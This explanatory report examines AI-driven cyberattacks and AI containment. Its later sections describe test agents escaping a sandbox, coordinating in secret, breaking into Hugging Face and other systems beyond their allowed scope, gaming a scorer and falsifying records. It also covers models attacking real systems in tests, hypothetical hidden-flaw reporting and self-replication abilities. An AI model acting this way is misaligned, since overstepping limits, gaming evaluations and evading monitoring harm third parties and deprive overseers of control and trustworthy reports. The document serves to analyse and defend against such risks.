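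The program gives its operator the speed to attack n-days, flaws that already have a fix, before defenders install the fix. Riley reports that Google thinks n-days may suit AI better than zero-days, because a fix limits how much material the AI has to read. The operator was probably not a beginner, since the program coordinates several agents and models.

Google did not establish how much damage the program had done. NDTV points out that the company did not name the victims or the operator, or say how many victims there were. Nor did it show that the stolen data on the same server came from an exploit the program had written, so the data could have come from another attack. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, which can get an attacker into an account without any exploit. A label on the server described exploit_agent as a "pilot". Records suggested an interest in French media,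 entertainment and education websites. Comments in Russian are the main clue to who ran the program.

In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee described an attacker automating exploitation "to gain unauthorised access to organisations", which suggests that some of the attacks worked. But she gave no example that outsiders could check.

Some news reports went further still, such as Otto's (2026) *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, which describes an operation with no human involved at any stage. But the sentence he quotes from Google covers only finding and exploiting the flaw. A person may have run the scripts for exploring a victim's network and leaving a way back in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google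 expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, so it evidently doesn't think exploit_agent was one.

Google also sells protection against such attacks, and its short summary of the findings, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promotes that product. This is a reason to rely on the details more than the title, but not to doubt the discovery.

### What Google's counts can show

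If AI were helping attackers a lot, they might be exploiting more flaws than before. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (30 September 2026) looks for such an increase. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) gives the main figures. The monthly rates for all exploited flaws are calculated from the totals.

| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
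|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Exploited zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates as high risk | 28 | 75 |

The monthly rate rose by about two thirds, but exploitation remained rare, affecting 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Google's totals are much lower than VulnCheck's 884 for 2025, so the trend within Google's data is more informative than any single total.

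Google suggests that n-days account for most of the growth. It defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. If the 11 zero-days a month are part of the 17.6, the remaining exploited flaws, the n-days, more than doubled from about 2.6 a month to 6.6. That increase accounts for only a little over half of the overall growth.

The increase in zero-days depends heavily on August, when Google counted 22. Without August, the 2026 average would be roughly 9.4 a month. Google counted 100 zero-days in 2023, or about 8.3 a month, and the yearly total is usually between 60 and 100, according to Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026). The monthly average for the first seven months of 2026 was slightly higher than in 2023, the busiest earlier year. August may be the start of a new trend or just an unusual month.

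These counts show how many flaws were exploited, but not whether AI helped. The number of flaws disclosed each month also rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, which gave attackers many more fixes to study. Some increase in exploited n-days would be unsurprising even if attackers had used no AI. Because so few flaws are exploited, a single busy campaign or a large batch of disclosures can also change a month's total, as Google itself cautions in ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026).

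Defenders' use of AI can also increase the number of flaws that attackers exploit. An AI agent built by the security company Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Help Net Security reports that one group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure and five more groups did so within seven. Rescorla worried about this kind of harm from publication. Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. Google thinks the gap mostly reflects where researchers point their AI tools, but such flaws are valuable to attackers whoever finds them.

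The counts could also understate what attackers have gained. Google counts flaws, so a flaw exploited against one company adds as much to the total as one exploited against hundreds. The two PaperCut flaws would add two, even though one campaign used them against 395 organizations. The total therefore barely reflects reach, which is the gain with the most evidence behind it.

Exploitation can also rise overall while falling at firms with early access to AI. If zero-days at Mosk's 13 firms fell from four a month to three, which is close to his uncertain best estimate, while everyone else's rose from four to eight, the total would still rise from 8 to 11. Mosk and Google used different records, so this example shows only that their findings are compatible. Attackers may also be moving to products whose makers have fewer resources.

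Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam says in ITPro that the modest rise in zero-days could mean that AI isn't yet much help in finding them, or that the best attackers use it without getting caught. He considers the second less likely because so many researchers are also using AI to look for zero-days. That is a reasonable guess, but someone who buys or finds a zero-day for spying has strong reason to use it rarely, so a low count is weak evidence about what states have gained.

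### Speed at the expense of stealth

Skeptics argue that finding and exploiting a flaw is only part of an attack. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer made a version of this argument in his 2021 article *The Subversive Trilemma*. Hackers make a system work against its owner, usually in secret. They need time to learn how the system works, and they can lose access if the owner notices them too soon. Maschmeyer argues that hackers therefore face a trade-off between speed, the intensity of the effects, and control over those effects. More of one tends to mean less of the others.

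The article's main evidence is Russia's operations against Ukraine. In 2017 the NotPetya malware did enormous damage, but it also spread far beyond Ukraine and hit companies in Russia. On this view, a fast AI agent could make an operation worse by setting off alarms or causing damage its operator didn't want. The article predates today's AI agents, so recent attacks are a better test of how far its argument applies to them.

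Much of the recent evidence supports it. Google says the new attack tools "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to detect. The FBI describes ARTEX as noisy. According to Hindustan Times, attackers have had to deal with invented details and even targets that don't exist, much as Claude in 2025 reported passwords that didn't work. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared after the October PHP fixes, and most did nothing.

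The argument is most persuasive for long-term spying and sabotage. Of the 42 zero-days from 2025 that Google could attribute, sellers of commercial spyware were the first to use 15 and states the first to use 12, Computer Weekly reports. Chinese groups mainly used theirs to gain long-term footholds in devices that are hard to monitor, so an agent that set off an alarm on the first day would defeat the purpose. Craig Costello, a computer scientist quoted in Information Age, thinks well-funded states still have an "edge" in long, carefully targeted operations.

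Yet the two Chinese groups in the ARTEX cases used a noisy kit. Perhaps they accepted the risk because they needed only a few successes among hundreds of targets. A free kit that criminals also use may make a state's involvement harder to prove.

AI can also help attackers deceive people. Help Net Security describes a suspected North Korean group that used AI-generated photographs for fake recruiters and persuaded employees of cryptocurrency companies to run harmful code. Once inside, the group named some of its access keys after Microsoft's Copilot assistant so that they would look ordinary. The photographs carried an invisible watermark that identified them as AI-generated to anyone who checked for it.

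Known AI attacks may also be easier to detect than AI attacks in general. Google found exploit_agent because its operator had left a server open to the internet, and researchers counted ARTEX control panels that were exposed in the same way. Careful attackers make fewer mistakes like these, so they are less likely to appear in any report. Google expects the tools to become harder to detect as the models improve.

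### Who loses to a noisy attack

Noise protects an organization only if someone notices it and can act in time. If an ARTEX attacker starts at midnight and gains privileged access to the PictureBox hospital's network in under three hours, an analyst on duty could disconnect the affected machine. If the hospital's only administrator doesn't read the alerts until eight in the morning, the attacker may have had the patients' scans for hours. Maschmeyer's trade-off still applies in the second case, but the attacker gives up very little because nobody was watching overnight.

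Stealing data quickly also takes less stealth than spying. A spy may want to read a ministry's email for years, while a criminal who has copied a bank's customer records still has them if the bank discovers the theft the next day. The skeptics' case is therefore stronger for major state operations than for ordinary crime.

Attacks can also be worthwhile even when most fail. The known break-ins amount to about 7 percent of Storm-0940's targets and 4 or 5 percent of Vapor Panda's, though the true rates may be higher. Suppose, using invented prices, that a skilled criminal charges $500 for a day's work on each target and succeeds against half of them, so that each success costs $1,000. An AI agent that costs $5 per attempt and succeeds one time in twenty would bring that down to $100. Its owner could then profit from victims worth a tenth as much, so a mediocre tool can put small organizations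 at risk even if it doesn't threaten a well-guarded bank.

Adam Marre, chief information security officer at the security company Arctic Wolf, similarly warns in KSL's *Expert* that small organizations can no longer count on being overlooked. Large organizations also have systems that get less attention than their main products, such as supplier portals, old services and tools for employees, and the FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against these. A bank that guards its public website well may still lose its customers' data through one of them.

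Most of these attacks use familiar weaknesses, including stolen passwords and missing updates, so familiar defenses still help. Automatic updates protect a laptop without anyone having to remember them. But Hindustan Times reports that most of the French supermarket refrigeration controllers that failed in cyberattacks in October were older models that no longer received patches. Whether or not AI was involved in those attacks, an AI agent could look for such devices at very little cost.

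India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, found that AI kits had cut the time between break-in and damage from days to a few hours in attacks on Indian organizations. It asks organizations to fix actively exploited flaws on internet-facing systems within 12 hours where feasible. Verizon reported that the median time for a full fix in 2025 was 43 days.

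## What does the skill add to an AI system that exceeds its limits?

In the attacks described so far, people chose the victims or built the programs that chose them. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could exploit flaws, and the agents used that skill to escape the test environment and get into Hugging Face's systems.

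For a simpler example, suppose the PictureBox hospital asks an agent to count last year's chest scans but gives it access to only one ward, so it can't do the job within its limits. An agent with no skill at finding flaws would have to report the problem, or perhaps invent a number. A more skilled agent could find the missing permission check and open every patient's scans. The agents differ only in this skill, since both are trying to count the scans and neither is trying to escape from anyone.

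### From a broken sandbox to loss of control

An agent can exploit a flaw in its sandbox, or in a service the sandbox lets it use, to reach other computers. There it may find credentials, such as passwords and access keys, that let it into further systems without any exploit. Controlling more computers also gives it more computing power. It can also keep its access after people fix the original flaw (called persistence), for example through an administrator account that nobody notices.

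All this could make an agent hard to remove from a network, but the agent would still need its model to produce every new action. The model usually runs on its developer's computers. If the developer switches the model off, the agent stops, however many networks it has broken into. Programs the agent left behind might keep running, but they could only do what it had already written them to do.

To keep running without its developer, the system would have to copy the model's weights (its trained parameters) onto computers outside the developer's control. It would then need enough specialized hardware to run them, money or stolen access to keep that hardware, and a way to coordinate its copies. It would also have to avoid detection, recover when people shut down some of its machines, and adapt as defenders learned its habits. Skill at finding flaws could help it steal the weights or take over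 computers, but not earn money, pass an identity check, or keep a large model running for months on a mixture of stolen machines.

AISI tested many of these abilities separately in *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tasks related to self-replication. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but in only 9 groups when AISI used the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and get past simple protections to copy model weights, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

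Claude 3.7 Sonnet is far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so its scores probably understate what current models can do. The protections it faced were also simple, but Astra has since broken targets that OpenAI modeled on its own internal systems. Still, success at separate tasks doesn't show that a model could complete all of them in sequence while people were trying to stop it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

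The most detailed evidence of what agents do with this skill comes from the companies involved and from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and records.

Beginning on 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of exploit writing. METR found that about 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack used an internal research model and about 5 percent used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. The agents were instructed to use only the flaw they had been given and warned that any other method would fail.

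OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work so that it could measure the models' full ability. According to its technical report, the agents also lacked two protections that OpenAI's products have: standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. The sandbox had no direct connection to the internet, but agents could fetch software packages through a shared internal service.

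Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible, and 198 have never been solved by any model. Agents given these tasks looked for other ways to pass. Some noticed they could leave messages for one another in the package service. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

The agents were trying to fool the program that scored the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret codes that prove an exploit succeeded. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, in which Wang and colleagues use AI checkers to read the record of each run. The agents expected a similar checker to reject any code they hadn't obtained through the intended flaw, so they began looking for information about the scoring, including at Hugging Face. OpenAI had never set up such a check. As far as METR could tell, the agents could have passed by submitting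 the codes they already had, so they didn't need the attack to cheat.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers and took full control of at least one machine. They also read credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private collections of code. In less than 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to administrative access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

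The agents also used exposed credentials belonging to customers of other services and took over a program that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud computing company. Later they broke into OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

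Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, using an AI system that sorts through security alerts. The company didn't know who was responsible, and thought the attacker might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved, although its staff had seen related activity since May.

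| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide that the test doesn't need to stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents overload the package service; OpenAI finds that they had gained administrator control of it, and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
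| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | OpenAI investigates an alert about unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the connection, informs Hugging Face and stops the tests |

### What the agents were trying to do

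Nothing in the published findings suggests that the agents planned to escape human control. In its later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face describes the whole intrusion as "an attempt to cheat the evaluation." OpenAI reached the same conclusion and thinks the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mostly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

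METR's view rests partly on an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 agents mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. The analysis also picked one main motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and the motives overlap, but in both cases the agents were trying to get a better score.

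Some of them also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then concluded that its chances were already close to zero and wrote, "Sacrifice rational." Most of the volunteers had little left to lose, so their behavior doesn't show how an agent would act if it still expected to succeed. But it counts against the idea that these agents put their own continuation first.

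The agents had no escape plan, but the attack wasn't an innocent mistake, because some of them recognized that it exceeded their limits. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, often shows whether it recognizes a limit. One agent noted that the user had authorized only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but went on, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in.

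Ethical objections occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). But in about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to do so.

About 7 percent of the agents also falsified parts of their own records. The cases METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. Some agents came closer to deceiving people when they attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes at Hugging Face.

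In 66 of the 100 cases, the agents' reasoning also showed a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, a motive that matters for loss of control. Such access is useful for almost any goal, so an agent can start collecting it without valuing power for its own sake. AI safety researchers have long predicted this, and call such aims instrumental because they serve some other goal, which for the July agents was a better test score.

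Training had probably encouraged this behavior. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. In another task, an agent had to give a post a particular time, but the website had no setting for this, so the agent took control of the computer and changed the time. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

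So an agent's ordinary pursuit of a goal can lead to a serious break-in, if "ordinary" includes habits that training has rewarded. The evidence about the agents' motives is limited, however. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They also had no mandate to investigate how the behavior arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

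### How much was the fault of weak safeguards?

OpenAI attributes the break-in to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" in which persistent agents faced impossible tasks and influenced one another. The impossible tasks clearly mattered, since they made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

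The missing safeguards probably mattered too. When OpenAI later tested models with the software and standing instructions from its products, their tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. The company also says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for, and METR didn't verify them. But the warnings in May and June show that people had chances to intervene.

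Some security specialists see little new in the attack apart from its speed and autonomy. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends familiar measures, such as isolating the machines that execute code and giving each account as few permissions as possible. Hugging Face, quoted in Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), explains that AI agents can test more routes and replace failed ones faster, which makes ordinary weaknesses more damaging for defenders.

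OpenAI had blocked the sandbox's direct access to the internet, and after the July outage it rebuilt the package service and closed the routes it knew about. Agents got out again within a day of the tests resuming, then exploited flaws that neither OpenAI nor the service's maker had known about. A less skilled agent that was just as determined to cheat might not have escaped.

In a similar incident earlier, on 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't reach. It tried to get out through the same package service but failed, leaving only a stray file behind. By 26 May, other agents with much the same motive had found a way out, partly with the help of information they had shared on an earlier message board.

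Whether a sandbox is strong enough therefore depends on what the agents inside it can do, and one that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for this year's. Better safeguards might well have prevented the break-in, but how good they had to be depended on the agents' skill.

The number of agents matters as well. Suppose that each of 20,000 agents independently has a one in 10,000 chance of getting out. These numbers are invented, but they show how small risks add up. The chance that at least one agent gets out is:

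1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86%

If safeguards make each agent a hundred times less likely to get out, the chance falls to about 2 percent. But if the developer then runs two million agents, the chance rises back to 86 percent. The calculation also assumes that the agents work separately. In July, the message board let hundreds of agents use what one had discovered, so a single success could do far more damage than it would if the agents were separate.

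### Other agents that crossed their limits

Axios reports that in the weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta both said that their own models had attacked real systems during tests before release. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organizations in tests going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

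Anthropic's tests were misconfigured, so these cases support the view that poor containment was to blame more strongly than the Hugging Face break-in does. They are also evidence that unauthorized attacks are not peculiar to one research model. METR mentions that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards too.

In AISI's tests, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, all in 10 of the 122 runs (about 8 percent). At least some agents that exceeded their limits once therefore did so again in the same run. A developer that stops a run at the first violation could prevent the later ones.

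A second AISI result is more directly relevant to what skill adds. In September 2026 the institute tested whether models would carry out a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on, when nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside the task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of Astra completed the attack in 29.2 percent of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. The runs were simulated, and OpenAI's cyber filters were switched off.

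This appears to contradict OpenAI's test, described earlier, in which GPT-5.6 Sol often strayed from its permitted target and Astra never did. The tests used different situations, and AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra, so later training may explain some of the difference.

Another possible reason is that AISI's figures count completed attacks, which depend on ability as well as behavior:

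share of runs with a completed attack = share with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose both models had tried the attack in 40 percent of runs, a figure invented for illustration. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have succeeded in about 16 percent of its attempts and Astra in 73 percent. A more skilled model could therefore complete almost five times as many unauthorized attacks without being any more inclined to attempt them. This means developers can't assume that behavior good enough for one model will be good enough for a more skilled one. If the next model is twice as likely to succeed when it tries, it has to try half as often just to keep the number of completed attacks the same.

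The simulation also adds uncertainty, because a model that recognized the targets as fake might have been more willing to attack them than real ones. But the Hugging Face agents recognized that they were attacking a real company, and most continued.

### Whether people could still stop the agents

The July break-in was a serious unauthorized action but not a loss of control, because people did stop the agents. Many of them, including all the main coordinators, stopped in the early hours of 12 July. METR thinks an outside process ended their runs but couldn't find out what it was. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access on 13 July, some of those still running decided to wait for it to return, and one posted on the message board that its route was closed. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and two days later it stopped all training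 and use of the model itself.

An off switch helps only if someone knows to use it. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its tests until nine days later. Finding everything that had to be switched off also took time. On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, OpenAI found and stopped another version of a model from the same family that was still in light use.

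The group's access and methods also survived without any agent having to preserve itself. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a new agent with a larger budget, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. After the first message board was wiped, agents set up a replacement, and some of them used a model that had trained while the first board existed.

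This is still far from a system that can sustain itself. The agents weren't paying for their own computing power, and their model ran on OpenAI's machines throughout. They also drew attention by crashing an important service and setting off several alerts. The incident therefore can't show whether they could have run a stolen copy of the model for months while people searched for it.

It also can't show whether the agents would have tried to leave OpenAI's computers for good. Leaving wouldn't have helped them, because their only aim was to get a passing score on a test that OpenAI was running. They might act differently on a year-long task if they expected someone to shut them down before they finished. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

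## Can AI developers use the skill to contain their own systems?

OpenAI could stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face because their model ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. The barriers that keep a model on its developer's computers are mostly software, such as the sandbox it works in, the network around the sandbox and the accounts that protect its weights. A developer can harden this software by using its own best model to find flaws, then repairing them before a thief or an agent exploits them.

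Fixing one flaw can help prevent both the theft of a model and its escape. For example, a flaw in a network gateway might let a thief in to copy the model's weights or let an agent out to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists weight theft and the risk that the company's own models hack their way out as separate risks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes a goal of preventing theft, sabotage and manipulation of its models. Since it developed Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes where it trains and tests them.

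Hardening also avoids much of the harm that worried Rescorla. A developer that finds a flaw in its own private code can install the fix at once without publishing it, whereas a hospital has to wait for a fix that attackers can study.

### What a thief gains from the weights

A criminal who pays for access to a model has to get requests past the developer's filters, and the developer can close the account. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters and retrain it to stop refusing. At first, such a theft is a misuse problem, much like the attacks that used ARTEX but with a stronger model.

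Theft becomes a control problem if the stolen copy exceeds the thief's limits too. Suppose the thief has the model steal money for weeks, and its agents begin breaking into systems the thief never chose. After the July break-in, OpenAI shut down its research model and quarantined the weights (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Neither step would have affected a copy on someone else's computers. Only the thief could have switched that copy off, and a thief probably has weaker monitoring than OpenAI and a strong reason not to call for help.

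Theft of a model's weights is not in itself loss of control, because the thief can still turn off the computers running the model. A large model also needs specialized hardware, which a state is more likely to have than a criminal gang. But getting a copy of the weights out of the developer's reach is one of the hardest steps for an AI system to do by itself, and a thief would do it for the system. Patching the flaw afterward would not recover the stolen weights.

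### Three attackers and one laboratory

The hardening argument treats thieves and agents alike, but they attack a laboratory from very different positions.

| | Outside criminal | State spy | Developer's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Outside the network | Outside, or inside through an employee or supplier | Inside, running code on the developer's machines |
| Time available | Days or weeks, until another target looks easier | Months or years | Hours or days per run, but over thousands of runs |
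| Cost of being noticed | Loses access and tries another company | Loses an operation that took a long time to prepare | Loses the run, and the developer may retrain the model |
| Need for outside access | Needs a way in and a way to get the weights out | The same, though an insider may provide the way in | Needs no way in, and needs a way out only to act beyond the laboratory |

The model's short runs can add up to an enormous effort. JFrog, whose software the July agents exploited, estimates in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that the whole chain of events took 3 million GPU hours, or about 340 years on a single GPU. The agents also had little to lose, although a model with longer-term aims might be more cautious.

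Joshua Saxe, who founded the Meta team that tests AI models' cybersecurity abilities, thinks that AI has so far favored defenders in society as a whole. In an interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, he points out that defenders have fixed tens of thousands of flaws, while attackers still rely mostly on deceiving people and exploiting known bugs. He is much more critical of the AI laboratories, describing a "Wild West" atmosphere among teams under great pressure to release new models.

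These views are compatible, because the balance between attackers and defenders across society is an average over many targets. Attackers never exploit most flaws, and a break-in at one hospital leaves the others running. Inside a laboratory, a single theft of the model's weights may be enough to do lasting harm. Defenders elsewhere also benefit from having a strong model before attackers do, but a laboratory can't get that lead over its own newest model, which is already running in the sandbox while the security team learns what it can do.

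A laboratory's software also gets less scrutiny from outsiders. Thousands of people search Firefox or Linux for flaws, but only the laboratory can search its own internal code and settings, which change constantly. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said in September that thousands of researchers build, modify and test the environments in which models train, which need many different tools and resources.

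But the laboratory has advantages that a hospital lacks. It can record everything its model does, give a scanning agent all the source code, and remove any software it doesn't need. Saxe thinks basic measures, such as better sandboxing and human monitoring for misbehavior, would have stopped the 2026 incidents. OpenAI says it had tested its sandbox, but the tests missed the flaws the agents used. Saxe expects containment to get harder as training runs grow and models improve.

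### How many flaws a scan leaves behind

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sandbox has 40 flaws that an agent could find and use to get out. The developer scans it with a model that catches each flaw with a probability of 95 percent, and repairs everything the model finds. If the model catches or misses each flaw independently, the chance that none remains is:

0.95^40 ≈ 13%

The scan did well by most standards, but on average it still left two ways out of the sandbox. If the sandbox had started with only 5 flaws, the same scan would have caught all of them 77 percent of the time.

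| Flaws before the scan | Chance of catching each flaw | Average number left | Chance that none remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 40 | 99% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.25 | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.05 | 95% |

In this example, the smaller sandbox is safer after the weaker scan than the large one is after the stronger scan, which misses a fifth as many flaws. To match the smaller sandbox's 77 percent, a scan of the large one would have to catch about 99.4 percent of its 40 flaws. Removing software the sandbox doesn't need may therefore help more than improving the scan, and it also removes flaws that nobody knows how to look for yet.

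Repeating the scan can catch flaws that earlier rounds missed, provided the model has some chance of catching them each time. Majumdar and Chavan's proof about repeated testing shows that if every round catches each of N flaws with a chance of at least ε, the chance that any remains after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. With 40 flaws and a 95 percent chance of catching each one per round, that limit is 10 percent after two rounds and 0.5 percent after three. But if the model missed two flaws because it can't recognize that kind of mistake, it may miss them in every round.

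A scan by the same model is still valuable in that case, because the model can't use the two flaws it can't find. The protection weakens when the developer runs a successor in the same sandbox. If the new model has an even chance of finding each of the two remaining flaws, it has a 75 percent chance of finding at least one. The developer would need to scan again with the new model, ideally with a second sandbox around the first in case the model escapes during the scan.

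Even the same model can find flaws in use that it missed in a scan, because it gets more attempts. If an agent finds a certain flaw in one run out of a thousand, a scan of 500 runs has a 39 percent chance of finding it, while 20,000 training runs would almost certainly find it. Anthropic now asks outside organizations that test its unreleased models to first have the model attack the sandbox at length, since a single evaluation can involve thousands of runs.

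The July break-in shows why running less software can be better than repairing it. The agents escaped through a package service, JFrog's Artifactory. On 27 July, JFrog announced that it had fixed the flaws OpenAI reported. ToolsLib (2026) cites a count of eight CVE entries credited to OpenAI, and JFrog's warning that several flaws together could allow a critical attack if a company had switched on anonymous access. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* notes that neither company has confirmed which of the flaws the agents exploited. The public records don't settle this either, because they list people as the finders. MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921* (2026), for example, names an OpenAI employee.

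JFrog protected its cloud customers itself, but organizations that run Artifactory on their own machines had to install the new version. JFrog says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but doesn't give that event's date. Agents had been reaching the internet through Artifactory since 26 May, so a fast repair doesn't mean the exposure was short.

The July fixes also didn't remove all of Artifactory's flaws. By 28 August there was another that affected the fixed version, and attackers went on to exploit it, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026). An organization that had removed Artifactory from its sandbox would not have needed to worry about any of these flaws.

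Removing software makes training less realistic, though. Saxe points out that OpenAI's agents could install packages because models do that in real work. A developer that cuts its models off from everything gets a safer sandbox but may train a less useful model.

### Can the developer trust the scan?

Suppose a misaligned model scans its own sandbox, finds ten ways out and reports nine. The nine flaws are real, and the developer fixes them all. The developer can't tell from the list that there was a tenth, because an honest model that had overlooked it would have produced the same list.

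Each new run of a model normally starts without memories of earlier runs, but a later run could find the tenth flaw again. Agents can also leave notes, as they did in July. The model might keep a hidden route open even without a plan to escape human control, if training had taught it that such routes lead to better scores.

To study how training can produce such a model, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In cybersecurity simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less in the same simulations. The experiment didn't test whether the model would report only some of the flaws it found, but a model that does these things for a higher score is a poor choice to inspect its own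 sandbox.

Ordinary training can also make a model's honesty harder to judge. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model had begun writing notes to an imagined reviewer. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic later found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Developers would then lose a way they might catch a flaw the model found but didn't report, which is to read what it wrote while it searched.

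Records that the model can't alter are better evidence than its own report. Finding a flaw usually involves testing it, so a log of everything the model ran may show a successful escape that the report omits. The July agents sometimes tried to erase or change their message logs, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that none of the observed attempts affected the logs that the company's graders and monitors see. This check is weaker if a model can recognize a flaw just by reading the code, because there is no test to record.

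A developer can also hide known flaws in the sandbox and count how many the model reports. A low count would be more informative than a high one, since a model might recognize the planted flaws and report only those. A second check by another company's model or by human experts is less likely to leave the same flaws unreported, though two models that learned from similar data may have the same gaps.

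Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a small part of the system, such as the program that decides which messages may leave the sandbox, never breaks a stated rule. A separate program checks every step of the proof, so even an untrusted model can write it. The proof covers only that rule, and it assumes that the hardware and surrounding software behave as expected. Proofs like this are impractical for large and constantly changing software, which is another reason to keep the barrier small.

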